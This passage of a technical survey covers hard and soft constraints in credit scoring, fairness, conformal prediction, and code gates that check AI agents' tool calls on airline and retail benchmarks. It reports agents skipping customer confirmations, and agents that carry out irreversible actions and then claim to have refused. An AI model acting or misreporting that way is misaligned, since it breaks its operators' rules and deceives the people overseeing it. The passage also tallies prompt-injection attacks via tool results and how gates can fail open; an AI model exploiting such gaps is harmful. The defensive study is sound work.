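All three methods enforce the rule, but the first two also block scores that the rule permits. A similar effect can occur in XGBoost, another popular program. According to its documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, with some settings the constraint can rule out every split that the program considers, which leaves the trees shallower than necessary.

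Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, the activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never falls as its input rises, the network's output can't fall when an input rises. The popular ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that with ReLU, a network constrained this way can only represent curves that get steeper or stay straight, so it could not learn that an extra £5,000 matters less to a rich applicant than to a poor one.

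Requiring every weight to be zero or negative provably solves the problem. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, and an even number of reversals restores the original direction. With four such layers, a ReLU network can approximate any monotone function.

Developers can also penalise violations during training, which is a soft constraint. Sartor and colleagues note that the penalties usually apply only to examples in the training data, so the order may not hold for an applicant unlike any of them. As an example of a hard constraint, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) mentions a credit bureau's patent on networks with constrained weights for credit-risk data.

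### The cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used three training programs to train tree ensembles on five public datasets, with and without constraints. One measure of quality was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Another was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for no default). The table shows how much the constraints worsened each measure, as a percentage of its unconstrained value, averaged over the three programs.

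| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

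The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The Polish data were the exception. Performance there was 14% to 16% worse on a measure that focuses on the rare bankruptcies, a loss that the AUC understates. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for so few companies, although five datasets are not enough to confirm this.

When Koklev deliberately reversed the direction of the constraints, the AUC fell far more, by 8.6% on average and by 21.2% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. He therefore advises leaving an input such as age unconstrained, because risk may fall with age and then rise again.

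### Equal rates for different groups

Suppose a bank's system flags applicants who are likely to default. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, define three common fairness conditions, which apply to this case as follows:

| Condition | What has to be equal in all groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | P(flag given group) |
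| Equalized odds | The share flagged among those who would default, and among those who would repay | P(flag given default and group), P(flag given repayment and group) |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged people who would default | P(default given flag and group) |

US employment regulators use a looser version of the first condition. Under their four-fifths rule, it is evidence of discrimination if an employer selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group.

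Removing race from the inputs does not ensure any of this. Nanfack (2022), in *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability*, points out that a person's district may reveal their race. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained models on the same law school data with and without race as an input, though not to test this point. The gap between racial groups in predicted bar exam passes was 35.1 percentage points with race and 34.2 without it.

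Developers can impose a fairness condition during training. One method, a soft constraint, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output and penalizes the first model whenever the prediction is right. Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, an approach that Narla traces to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), separate cut-offs gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than changes in training did, but the models in that comparison were trained on artificial data designed to protect privacy.

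Sometimes no cut-off produces exactly the required rate. If a cut-off of 0.60 approves 40% of a group and 0.55 approves 50%, a program can reach 45% by using each half the time. An applicant who scores 0.57 is then approved or refused at random. Narla noticed that identical runs of his software gave different results, and discovered that it was choosing between cut-offs in this way.

### How well separate cut-offs work

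Narla tested demographic parity on models for lending, criminal justice, health care, education and other fields. When the original gap between groups was more than 20 percentage points, using a separate cut-off for each group reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was less than 5 points, separate cut-offs widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

Four of the five failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. One test set included a single Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in 13 of 14 cases. The fifth failure came from choosing the cut-offs on the same records used to train the model, which it could predict almost perfectly. With fresh records, that gap fell from 23.5 points to 0.7.

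The loss in accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, but one lost 15.9 points of accuracy and another only 1.0.

The Lending Club results show that a system can satisfy a fairness condition without helping anyone. One model originally predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, and did so 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. After the adjustment, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, while the true default rate was 20%. Narla's software also changed how it weighed different errors, so the fairness condition may not be the only cause. But demographic parity allows such a result because it limits only the difference between groups.

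The data can also hide a disparity. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

### Limits that contradict each other

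A bank might reasonably want three things to be equal in two groups:

- precision (PPV), the share of flagged people who would default;
- the detection rate (TPR), the share of defaulters that the system flags;
- the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people who would repay but get a flag anyway.

If the groups default at different rates, the bank usually can't have all three. Let p be the share of a group of N people who would default. The system correctly flags p × TPR × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay gives

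FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show the conflict. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. Here is the calculation for 1,000 people in each group, with precision and detection both at 80%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
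| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The bank could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people, but precision in that group would fall to 50%. It could instead lower group A's rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but it would then detect only 20% of that group's defaulters.

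The dispute over the COMPAS rearrest score arose from this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, with equal precision and equal detection, the formula gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of Black reoffenders, which raised the ratio further. The formula uses recorded outcomes, so if police arrest one group more readily, the base rates are misleading.

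Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for calibration, which means that of the people in each group who score 30%, for example, 30% do default. They also want defaulters to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who repay. Call these two averages u and v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its default rate, so

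p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

in each group. Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means that the scores predict every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if the conditions have to hold only approximately, and that it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

No useful system can therefore meet a specification that demands all of these conditions, so someone has to decide which matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Chouldechova works out what unequal error rates would mean for sentencing. Suppose a high-risk label leads to three years in prison and a low-risk label to one, and the false-positive rates are 20% for group A and 5% for group B, as in the table. Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A then serve an average of 0.3 years more than those in group B (2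 years × 0.15), even though precision is equal for the two groups.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A system that abstains decides only when its confidence reaches some level λ, and otherwise passes the case on. To choose λ, developers test the model on labelled cases that it did not learn from. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe a method that guarantees

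P(the decision is correct, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, at least 95% of the decisions that the system makes itself are correct. The developers also choose δ, the small chance that this guarantee fails because the test cases happen to be unrepresentative.

A stricter λ does not always support a stronger guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues tried the method on images of skin lesions and tumour tissue, the accuracy it could guarantee eventually fell as the system rejected more cases, because too few test cases remained. The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases the system passes on, whose outcome depends on the doctor or loan officer who receives them.

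Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty differently, by giving a set of possible answers. A simple version for skin lesions works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled images that the model did not learn from.
2. For each image, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high number means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the numbers and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
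4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most 0.7, that is, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a mole a 55% probability of being harmless, 35% of being a melanoma and 10% of being something else, the set contains "harmless" and "melanoma", and the clinic can send the patient to a dermatologist.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%. This is because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes her diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will then be large.

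### What 90% coverage means for one patient

The 90% is an average over patients, so a particular patient's set does not necessarily have a 90% chance of containing the correct diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. If the sets contained the correct diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of Black patients, the average would still be just over 90%. In their experiment on skin lesions, the sets met the target overall but fell short of it for melanoma and exceeded it for ordinary moles.

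Two studies found the same pattern in other medical data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction reached its overall coverage target on hospital records but fell short for several clinically important groups. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, coverage above the target for easy patients masked coverage below it for high-risk ones. Adjustments for particular groups brought coverage back to the target for most of them, but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 patients for calibration.

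It may seem natural to let the system decide whenever the set contains only one answer. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against this with an example that has two possible diagnoses. Both of these systems have 90% coverage:

| | One answer, correct | One answer, wrong | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| System 2 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

If a clinic automated the cases with one answer, the first system would be right 89% of the time and the second would always be wrong. A clinic that wants to automate only the safe cases needs the guarantee for confidence above λ, because it applies to the decisions the system makes. But that guarantee is also an average, so a small group can still get poor results when it holds.

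### When the population changes

A limit that holds in every case depends only on the decision procedure, while a guarantee about averages also depends on who applies.

| Limit | What the guarantee covers | After the population changes |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% rule | Each decision | It still holds |
| Monotonicity | Every pair of files that differ only in the constrained input | It still holds, though the scores may be less accurate |
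| Equalized odds | The average in each group | It holds if defaulters and repayers in each group still look as they did before |
| Demographic parity, predictive parity | The average in each group | They usually fail if default rates change by different amounts |
| Confidence above λ, conformal prediction | The average over cases like those used for calibration | They may fail until developers recalibrate |

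Asiaee and Aryan explain the difference between the fairness conditions. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups would default, and the system flags 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers in both. The share of a group that it flags is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

which is 32% for each group. Then a large employer closes, and the default rate in one group rises to 40%. If the group's defaulters and repayers still have the same kinds of files as before, the system flags the same share of each, so equalized odds survives. But it now flags 44% of that group and 32% of the other, which breaks demographic parity although nobody has changed the model. Precision, which was 50% in both groups, rises to 73% in the affected one, so predictive parity fails too.

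Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity fails after such a change if the system is better than chance in both groups, unless the changes in the two groups happen to balance exactly. Their remedy is to estimate the new default rates from recent applications, without waiting to see who repays, and move the cut-offs. This assumes that defaulters' files still look the same as before. A recession that causes people with excellent files to default would violate that assumption, and equalized odds could then fail too.

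The limit may change who applies. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites research in which the pool of applicants responds to a bank's lending policy, so a fixed fairness rule has unintended long-term effects.

Conformal prediction fails for a similar reason. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on images from three clinics, and its coverage fell below the target on images from two others. Coverage also fell below the target when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. Recalibration needs labelled cases, which a pathologist can provide fairly quickly, but a bank may wait years to learn which of its new borrowers default.

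Developers can also allow in advance for some change in the population. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the worst unfairness in any population close to the sample. This figure is meant as a safety margin, and it was usually higher than the true unfairness in 10,000 trials on home-equity credit data, each with a sample of 1,000 applications.

Otherwise, someone has to keep measuring the gap between groups. Narla tested a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds 10 percentage points at each check and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. In a simulation where the gaps gradually returned, the monitor took seven or eight checks to catch five models that had at first met the 10-point limit. It missed another whose gap peaked at about 13 points. By the time such an alarm goes off, the bank has already refused some people while the gap was above the limit.

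## Rule checks on the actions of software agents

The airline's cancellation policy works more like the 40% rule than a fairness condition. It applies to one booking at a time, so a gate can test each proposed cancellation separately. The gate doesn't need to forecast how the environment will develop or have access to the language model's probabilities. However, someone has to turn the policy into code, which is the harder part.

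### How a gate handles a tool call

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

It can read the same records as the agent but cannot change them, and it does not call a language model. Suppose the agent proposes cancelling the uninsured economy ticket that a customer bought a month ago:

1. The agent writes a call that contains the tool's name and the reservation number.
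2. Software between the agent and the tool holds the call back and runs the gate.
3. The gate compares the booking time, cabin, insurance and flight status with the policy and finds no permitted ground.
4. The cancellation tool does not run. The agent receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result.
5. The agent can then try something else, such as telling the customer that the airline does not allow the cancellation.

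Some gates can let violations through. Reddy and colleagues' software allows a call to go ahead if a gate crashes, so that a programming error does not stop legitimate work. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) sends a proposal back at most twice and then lets the next one through unchecked, so that the agent cannot get stuck. It is therefore a soft constraint, even though ordinary code does much of the checking.

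Missing facts cause a similar problem. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, such as "the ticket is basic economy", so it lets the call through if the ticket type is unknown. A precondition blocks a call until something is true, such as "the customer has confirmed", so a missing fact blocks the call. The software generally uses preconditions for confirmations and permissions. It also takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent cannot get a call through by claiming that the customer agreed.

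Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for checking every attempted access at the point of use, because a gate controls only the calls that reach it.

### Instructions and model judges

The simplest alternative is to put the policy in the agent's prompt. Yu and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks with the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, a fairly small open model. Of the model's calls that changed the database, 66.3% broke at least one of the 16 policy clauses that the researchers had written as code. The most common violation was making a change without the customer's explicit confirmation. The share falls to 36.8% if one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together. Stronger models probably do better, but an instruction in the prompt can't guarantee that they follow the policy.

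Another option is to have a second model judge each call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) does this with a checklist for each tool. It divides the airline's requirements into those about a call's arguments and those about the process, such as listing the details of a change and getting a "yes" first. A model can judge from the conversation whether a customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling, a distinction that is hard to code. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a model to judge calls when nobody has coded the policy or the necessary facts are unavailable beforehand, but recommends using complete code checks directly where they exist.

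Judges make mistakes that a simple program would not. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, review 160 calls, and it disagreed with their rule checker about 77 of them. The records showed that the judge was wrong about the facts in 30 cases and that the checker had missed a violation in three. Nearly all the other disagreements depended on how to read the confirmation clause. In four cases, the judge wrongly placed a booking made 23 hours earlier outside the 24-hour limit. Judges are also slower than a gate, which decides in microseconds. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of *PolicyGuard*, conversations took 74% longer on average.

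*Think Before You Act* combines the two approaches. Code checks the records, and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did on the 50 airline tasks with different parts of the system switched on.

| Check on each database change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Send every change back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
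| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and model's answers | 72.0% |

Code accounts for most of the gain. The last two rows differ by only two tasks, and each configuration ran once. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once helped as much as the full system, so part of a gate's benefit may come from giving the agent a second try.

### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested gates made only of code on the same 50 tasks. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini was the agent, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. The researchers ran each task five times without the gates and five times with them, and the benchmark's own program scored the results.

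Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. An operator who read the transcript would have seen what looked like a completed task. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs but solved only 8% of the tasks in every one of its five runs, and trying again doesn't help an operator who cannot tell which runs have failed.

The four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

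Success improved most on the 26 tasks in which at least one gate rejected a call, rising from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues checked whether the rejections were right by comparing them with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call.

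| Gate | What it is meant to block | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not looked up | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging the wrong amount for bags, or removing bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A fixed program gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong, so a company has to audit its gates as well as its agent.

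Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, the success rate fell only when they removed that one. The passenger-count gate was right every time but did not raise the success rate. A correct rejection prevents a violation, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

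The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. The agents solved this task in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate takes the booking time from the database, so the customer's false claim doesn't affect the check.

The evidence for a newer model is weaker. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so this model still attempted forbidden changes. The gates also worsened results on three tasks in which they rejected calls.

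OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with stronger models, which may leave less for a gate to catch. In *Think Before You Act*, the gate sent back 0.08 proposals per run from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.39 from the older GPT-4.1. The share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four agent models and fell for two.

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. More forceful wording probably wouldn't have helped with the lying customer, because there the agent already has the rule but is given the wrong facts. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gates might do less well on new tasks.

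### When tools already enforce the rules

Gates added nothing measurable where the tools already rejected forbidden calls. In the benchmark's retail tasks, for example, the tool that cancels an order checks that the order is still pending, so a gate can only duplicate that check. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A bug in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted, explains most of the fall. On a second benchmark, which tests function calls and has no written policy, the gate rejected nothing in 200 conversations.

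Reddy and colleagues conclude that a company should leave out redundant gates or build the policy into the tool itself. The airline could rewrite its cancellation tool to enforce the policy, which would provide the same hard constraint without a separate gate.

A successful run can still contain violations, however. When Yu and colleagues ran the retail tasks, their gate left success about the same (52.4% without it and 50.2% with it), but the share of database changes that broke a coded clause fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most rejections were for missing confirmations. An agent that skips the confirmation but makes the change the customer wanted still leaves the database in the right state. Of the 239 successful retail runs without a gate, 52 contained a violation. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 66.3% of changes to 2.6%, partly because the agent made only a third as many changes.

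### From a sentence to a test

Yu and colleagues' software turns written policies into gates, and one of its examples is the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The software has to find the tool that the sentence is about and a condition that a program can check. It arrives at this test:

reject if the tool is "update flights" and the reservation's cabin is basic economy.

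It then confirms that the tool exists, that the program knows how to look up a cabin, and that the call includes a reservation number to look it up with. The test passes all of these checks and is still too broad, because the agent uses the same tool to change the cabin. The airline's policy allows a basic economy customer to move to a better cabin if the flights stay the same, and this test would refuse the upgrade. A closer version is:

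reject if the tool is "update flights", the cabin is basic economy, and the proposed flights differ from the booked ones.

Suppose a customer pays to upgrade from basic economy and then asks for a different flight. The gate allows the upgrade because the flights have not changed, and it allows the flight change because the ticket is no longer basic economy. The airline may be happy to sell flexibility this way, or it may regard the two steps as a way around its rule. The rule's wording does not settle this, but the gate has to either allow the change or block it. To block it, the gate must also look up which cabin the customer originally bought.

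The confirmation clause has a similar gap. It requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes", but does not specify whether one "yes" can cover three changes. Yu and colleagues' checker requires one for each change. That choice alone accounts for the difference between 66.3% and 36.8% in their measurements. They omitted the duty to list the details from the checker because a program cannot easily tell whether the agent has listed them properly.

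### Rules that language models draft

Because writing rules by hand is slow, several systems have a language model draft them. Yu and colleagues had Gemma draft rules five times for each policy and kept those that appeared in most of the drafts. Structural defects affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. Repairing the rules and merging duplicates left 10 for the airline and 5 for the retailer.

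These defects can make an agent useless. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first, so one draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done this, including the two tools it needs to identify the customer. A draft rule for the airline required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. A simple program can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

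Other faults show up only in use. In a telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The draft rule instead banned payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations that had been successful, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

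People can also correct rules that a program drafts. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a program drafted 45 rules for 43 tools to cover the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom policies, and people then reviewed the rules. Two of them are still stricter than the policies they come from.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One of their examples concerns an agent that can transfer money:

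- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer;
- condition: the recipient is not a family member;
- response: ask the user.

The system can also respond to a rule violation by stopping, carrying out some other fixed action, or having the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider does not make the rule a hard constraint, as the other two responses do, because the model may still choose badly.

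Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand and tried them on a simulated household robot. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to wet, which include plants but not laptops. Without rules, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in one category, and with them it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

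OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, then wrote rules for the same robot from a few examples and short guidelines. The rules blocked 71% of dangerous actions (recall), and 96% of the actions they blocked were dangerous (precision). One rule failed to stop the robot from heating a kettle full of wine. Another banned all pouring because its guideline was vague. In a test with a program-writing agent, some of o1's rules protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones.

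### Facts that a language model supplies

A rule can be exact and still depend on a fact that is not in any database. In some systems, a language model supplies such facts to the rule check each time the agent proposes an action.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a request in plain English, such as a rule about which hospital staff may see which records. The process has four steps:

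1. A language model drafts a short program that allows or denies an action, and a list of conditions that the program must meet.
2. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the likeliest reading if no user is available.
3. It generates test cases and has the model correct the program until they pass.
4. A verifier, which is software that proves facts about programs, tries to prove that the program meets the conditions. If it can't, the model revises the draft.

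When the agent later proposes an action, another call to a language model reads the situation and fills in the program's inputs, such as the user's role and the records requested. The proof guarantees that the program gives the right answer for those inputs, but not that the inputs are true. If the model lists a nurse as a doctor, the program will apply the rule for doctors. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that the user has to check that the conditions express what they meant.

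The system was tested on agents that attackers tried to misdirect, for example by hiding instructions in a tool's results. The table gives averages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A model judges whether each action complies | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard ends the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| VeriGuard blocks the tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
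| VeriGuard warns the agent, which may still go ahead | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| VeriGuard blocks the call and the agent makes a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The judge stopped every attack here too. When VeriGuard only blocked calls, the agent completed only slightly more tasks than it did with the judge, so much of VeriGuard's advantage may come from letting the agent replan. The warning without a block is a soft constraint, and with it about one attack in eight still succeeded.

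*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model's role further. It describes each proposed action by a fixed set of records, each with only a few possible values. Software fills in most of them directly, such as whether the action sends data outside the company. A language model fills in some others by choosing from a list, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted document. Fixed rules then determine from these values whether the action is allowed.

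Because the records have finitely many values, a solver can check the rules before anyone uses them. It searches for a combination of values r and a verdict v for which

the rules give v for r, but v breaks a stated safety requirement.

If it finds one, a language model revises the rules, and if none exists, the rules are ready for use. As with VeriGuard, the proof does not cover a wrong value that the language model supplies.

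ActGov cut successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.6% to 0.7% on AgentDyn, a test with changing tasks and hidden instructions. Its rules, which came from examples of similar tasks, also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues instead used rules developed for a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks. Rules that prevent attacks in an unfamiliar setting may do so mainly by blocking nearly everything.

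### Unforeseen harms

Written prohibitions miss harms that nobody foresaw, as with the rules that protected only the files in the examples. An agent tidying a folder might overwrite the only copy of a document, and no rule will stop it if nobody thought of that. Companies can add a rule after each accident, but agents keep getting new tools and abilities.

The airline data contain a milder version of the problem. *Think Before You Act* examined 101 incorrect database changes and found that 42 of them failed none of the questions drawn from the policy. Those questions covered what the airline allows but not everything the customer had asked for. For example, if a customer has two bookings eligible for cancellation, the agent can cancel the wrong one without violating the policy.

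One proposed remedy is to check before every action whether anyone can undo it. If not, the agent has to stop and ask a person. This would protect the document in the folder without a rule about documents. It would also give a customer with two bookings a chance to notice the mistake.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. The airline examples here are illustrations.

| Class | Example |
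|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up a reservation |
| Can be undone exactly | Correcting a phone number |
| Can be made good, but at a cost | Cancelling a ticket and rebooking at today's fare |
| Can be neither undone nor made good | Sending a passenger's details to a stranger |

*POLAR* (2026) adds a class for actions that can be undone only for a limited time and gives each class a score. An action that can be exactly reversed gets a weight w. One that can only be compensated for gets w × (1 − loss), where loss is the unrecoverable share. An action that can be undone only before a deadline gets w until then and zero afterwards. Actions that use something up or have effects outside the system get zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) draws on a public specification and registry of such classes, which could save each company from classifying its tools from scratch.

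*Revisable by Design* argues that once an agent has taken an action that clashes with a new instruction, only different tools can make that action easier to correct, not a better model or prompt. For example, an airline could have its cancellation tool hold the seat for an hour before releasing it. Many mistakes would then be reversible, including some nobody had predicted.

### Difficulties with asking whether an action is reversible

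Someone or something has to decide whether an action is reversible. *POLAR* compares its method with a language model that reads the tool's name and arguments and replies "reversible" or "irreversible". But the right answer may depend on facts that are not in the call. For example, an agent can reverse a passenger's cancellation by rebooking only if there are seats left. A fixed list that classifies each tool is easier to check, but it is also written in advance and has the same gaps as a list of prohibitions.

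Asking a person for approval is a safeguard only if the person thinks before answering. Many ordinary actions are irreversible, including every email and most payments, so an agent that stops for all of them will ask very often. People who get these requests all day may approve them unread. The person approving may also want something the rules forbid. An airline customer who wants a cancellation they aren't eligible for will confirm it, so the airline still needs its eligibility rule.

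Some harms build up from steps that are each reversible or trivial. For example, a chatbot can make a lonely user more dependent on it over months, although no single message does lasting damage. A reversible action can also be wrong. If a bank unfairly refused loans to one group, reversing each refusal the next day would not make the refusals fair.

An operator cannot rely on an agent to check its own actions against the rules. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, found that some carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A program outside the agent therefore has to check the action before the tool runs.

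A company could use the test as a default for tools that no specific rule covers, requiring approval for each one until someone has classified it as reversible. The agent would then ask for approval in situations nobody foresaw instead of going ahead. This default would make the system less permissive. An agent completed only 10.0% of tasks under ActGov's unfamiliar rules, which shows how far an overly restrictive default can reduce task completion.

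## Using limits and explanations together

When a limit blocks a decision, it can supply a true reason for the block, as the airline's gate does when it rejects a cancellation. An explanation can also show that a limit is missing or mistaken, and restricting a model can make its explanations more informative.

### Exact reasons for what a limit blocks

A refusal is easy to report when a single rule causes it ("refused under rule 4"), but harder when several rules block a request only in combination. Suppose the bank with the 40% rule on repayments also requires borrowers to repay within five years. An applicant who earns £25,000 asks for £60,000. Ignoring interest, she could repay at most £10,000 a year, or £50,000 in total, so the bank has to refuse. Neither rule alone would block the loan, because she could take six years to repay without the five-year rule, or pay £12,000 a year without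 the 40% rule.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) defines two terms that apply here. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. In this case it consists of both rules and the applicant's request. A minimal correction subset is a set of constraints whose removal makes the problem solvable, with none removed unnecessarily. Each of the three constraints is such a set on its own, so she could also ask for £50,000.

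In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) applies this to satellites that photograph the Earth. A satellite can take a picture only if it has room to store the data and later passes a ground station that can receive it. To explain why an order is impossible, the program forces the order into the schedule and then removes the other constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if removing it makes the schedule possible. The constraints that remain are a minimal reason why the order is impossible.

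In Khan's test, the scheduler accepted one of ten orders and found seven impossible. The reasons for those seven contained about two constraints each. Khan compared them with a post-hoc explainer that looked only at the finished schedule:

- For two of the seven orders, the post-hoc explainer cited a missing ground contact as well as full storage. Storage alone blocked them, so an operator might have paid for a ground contact that changed nothing.
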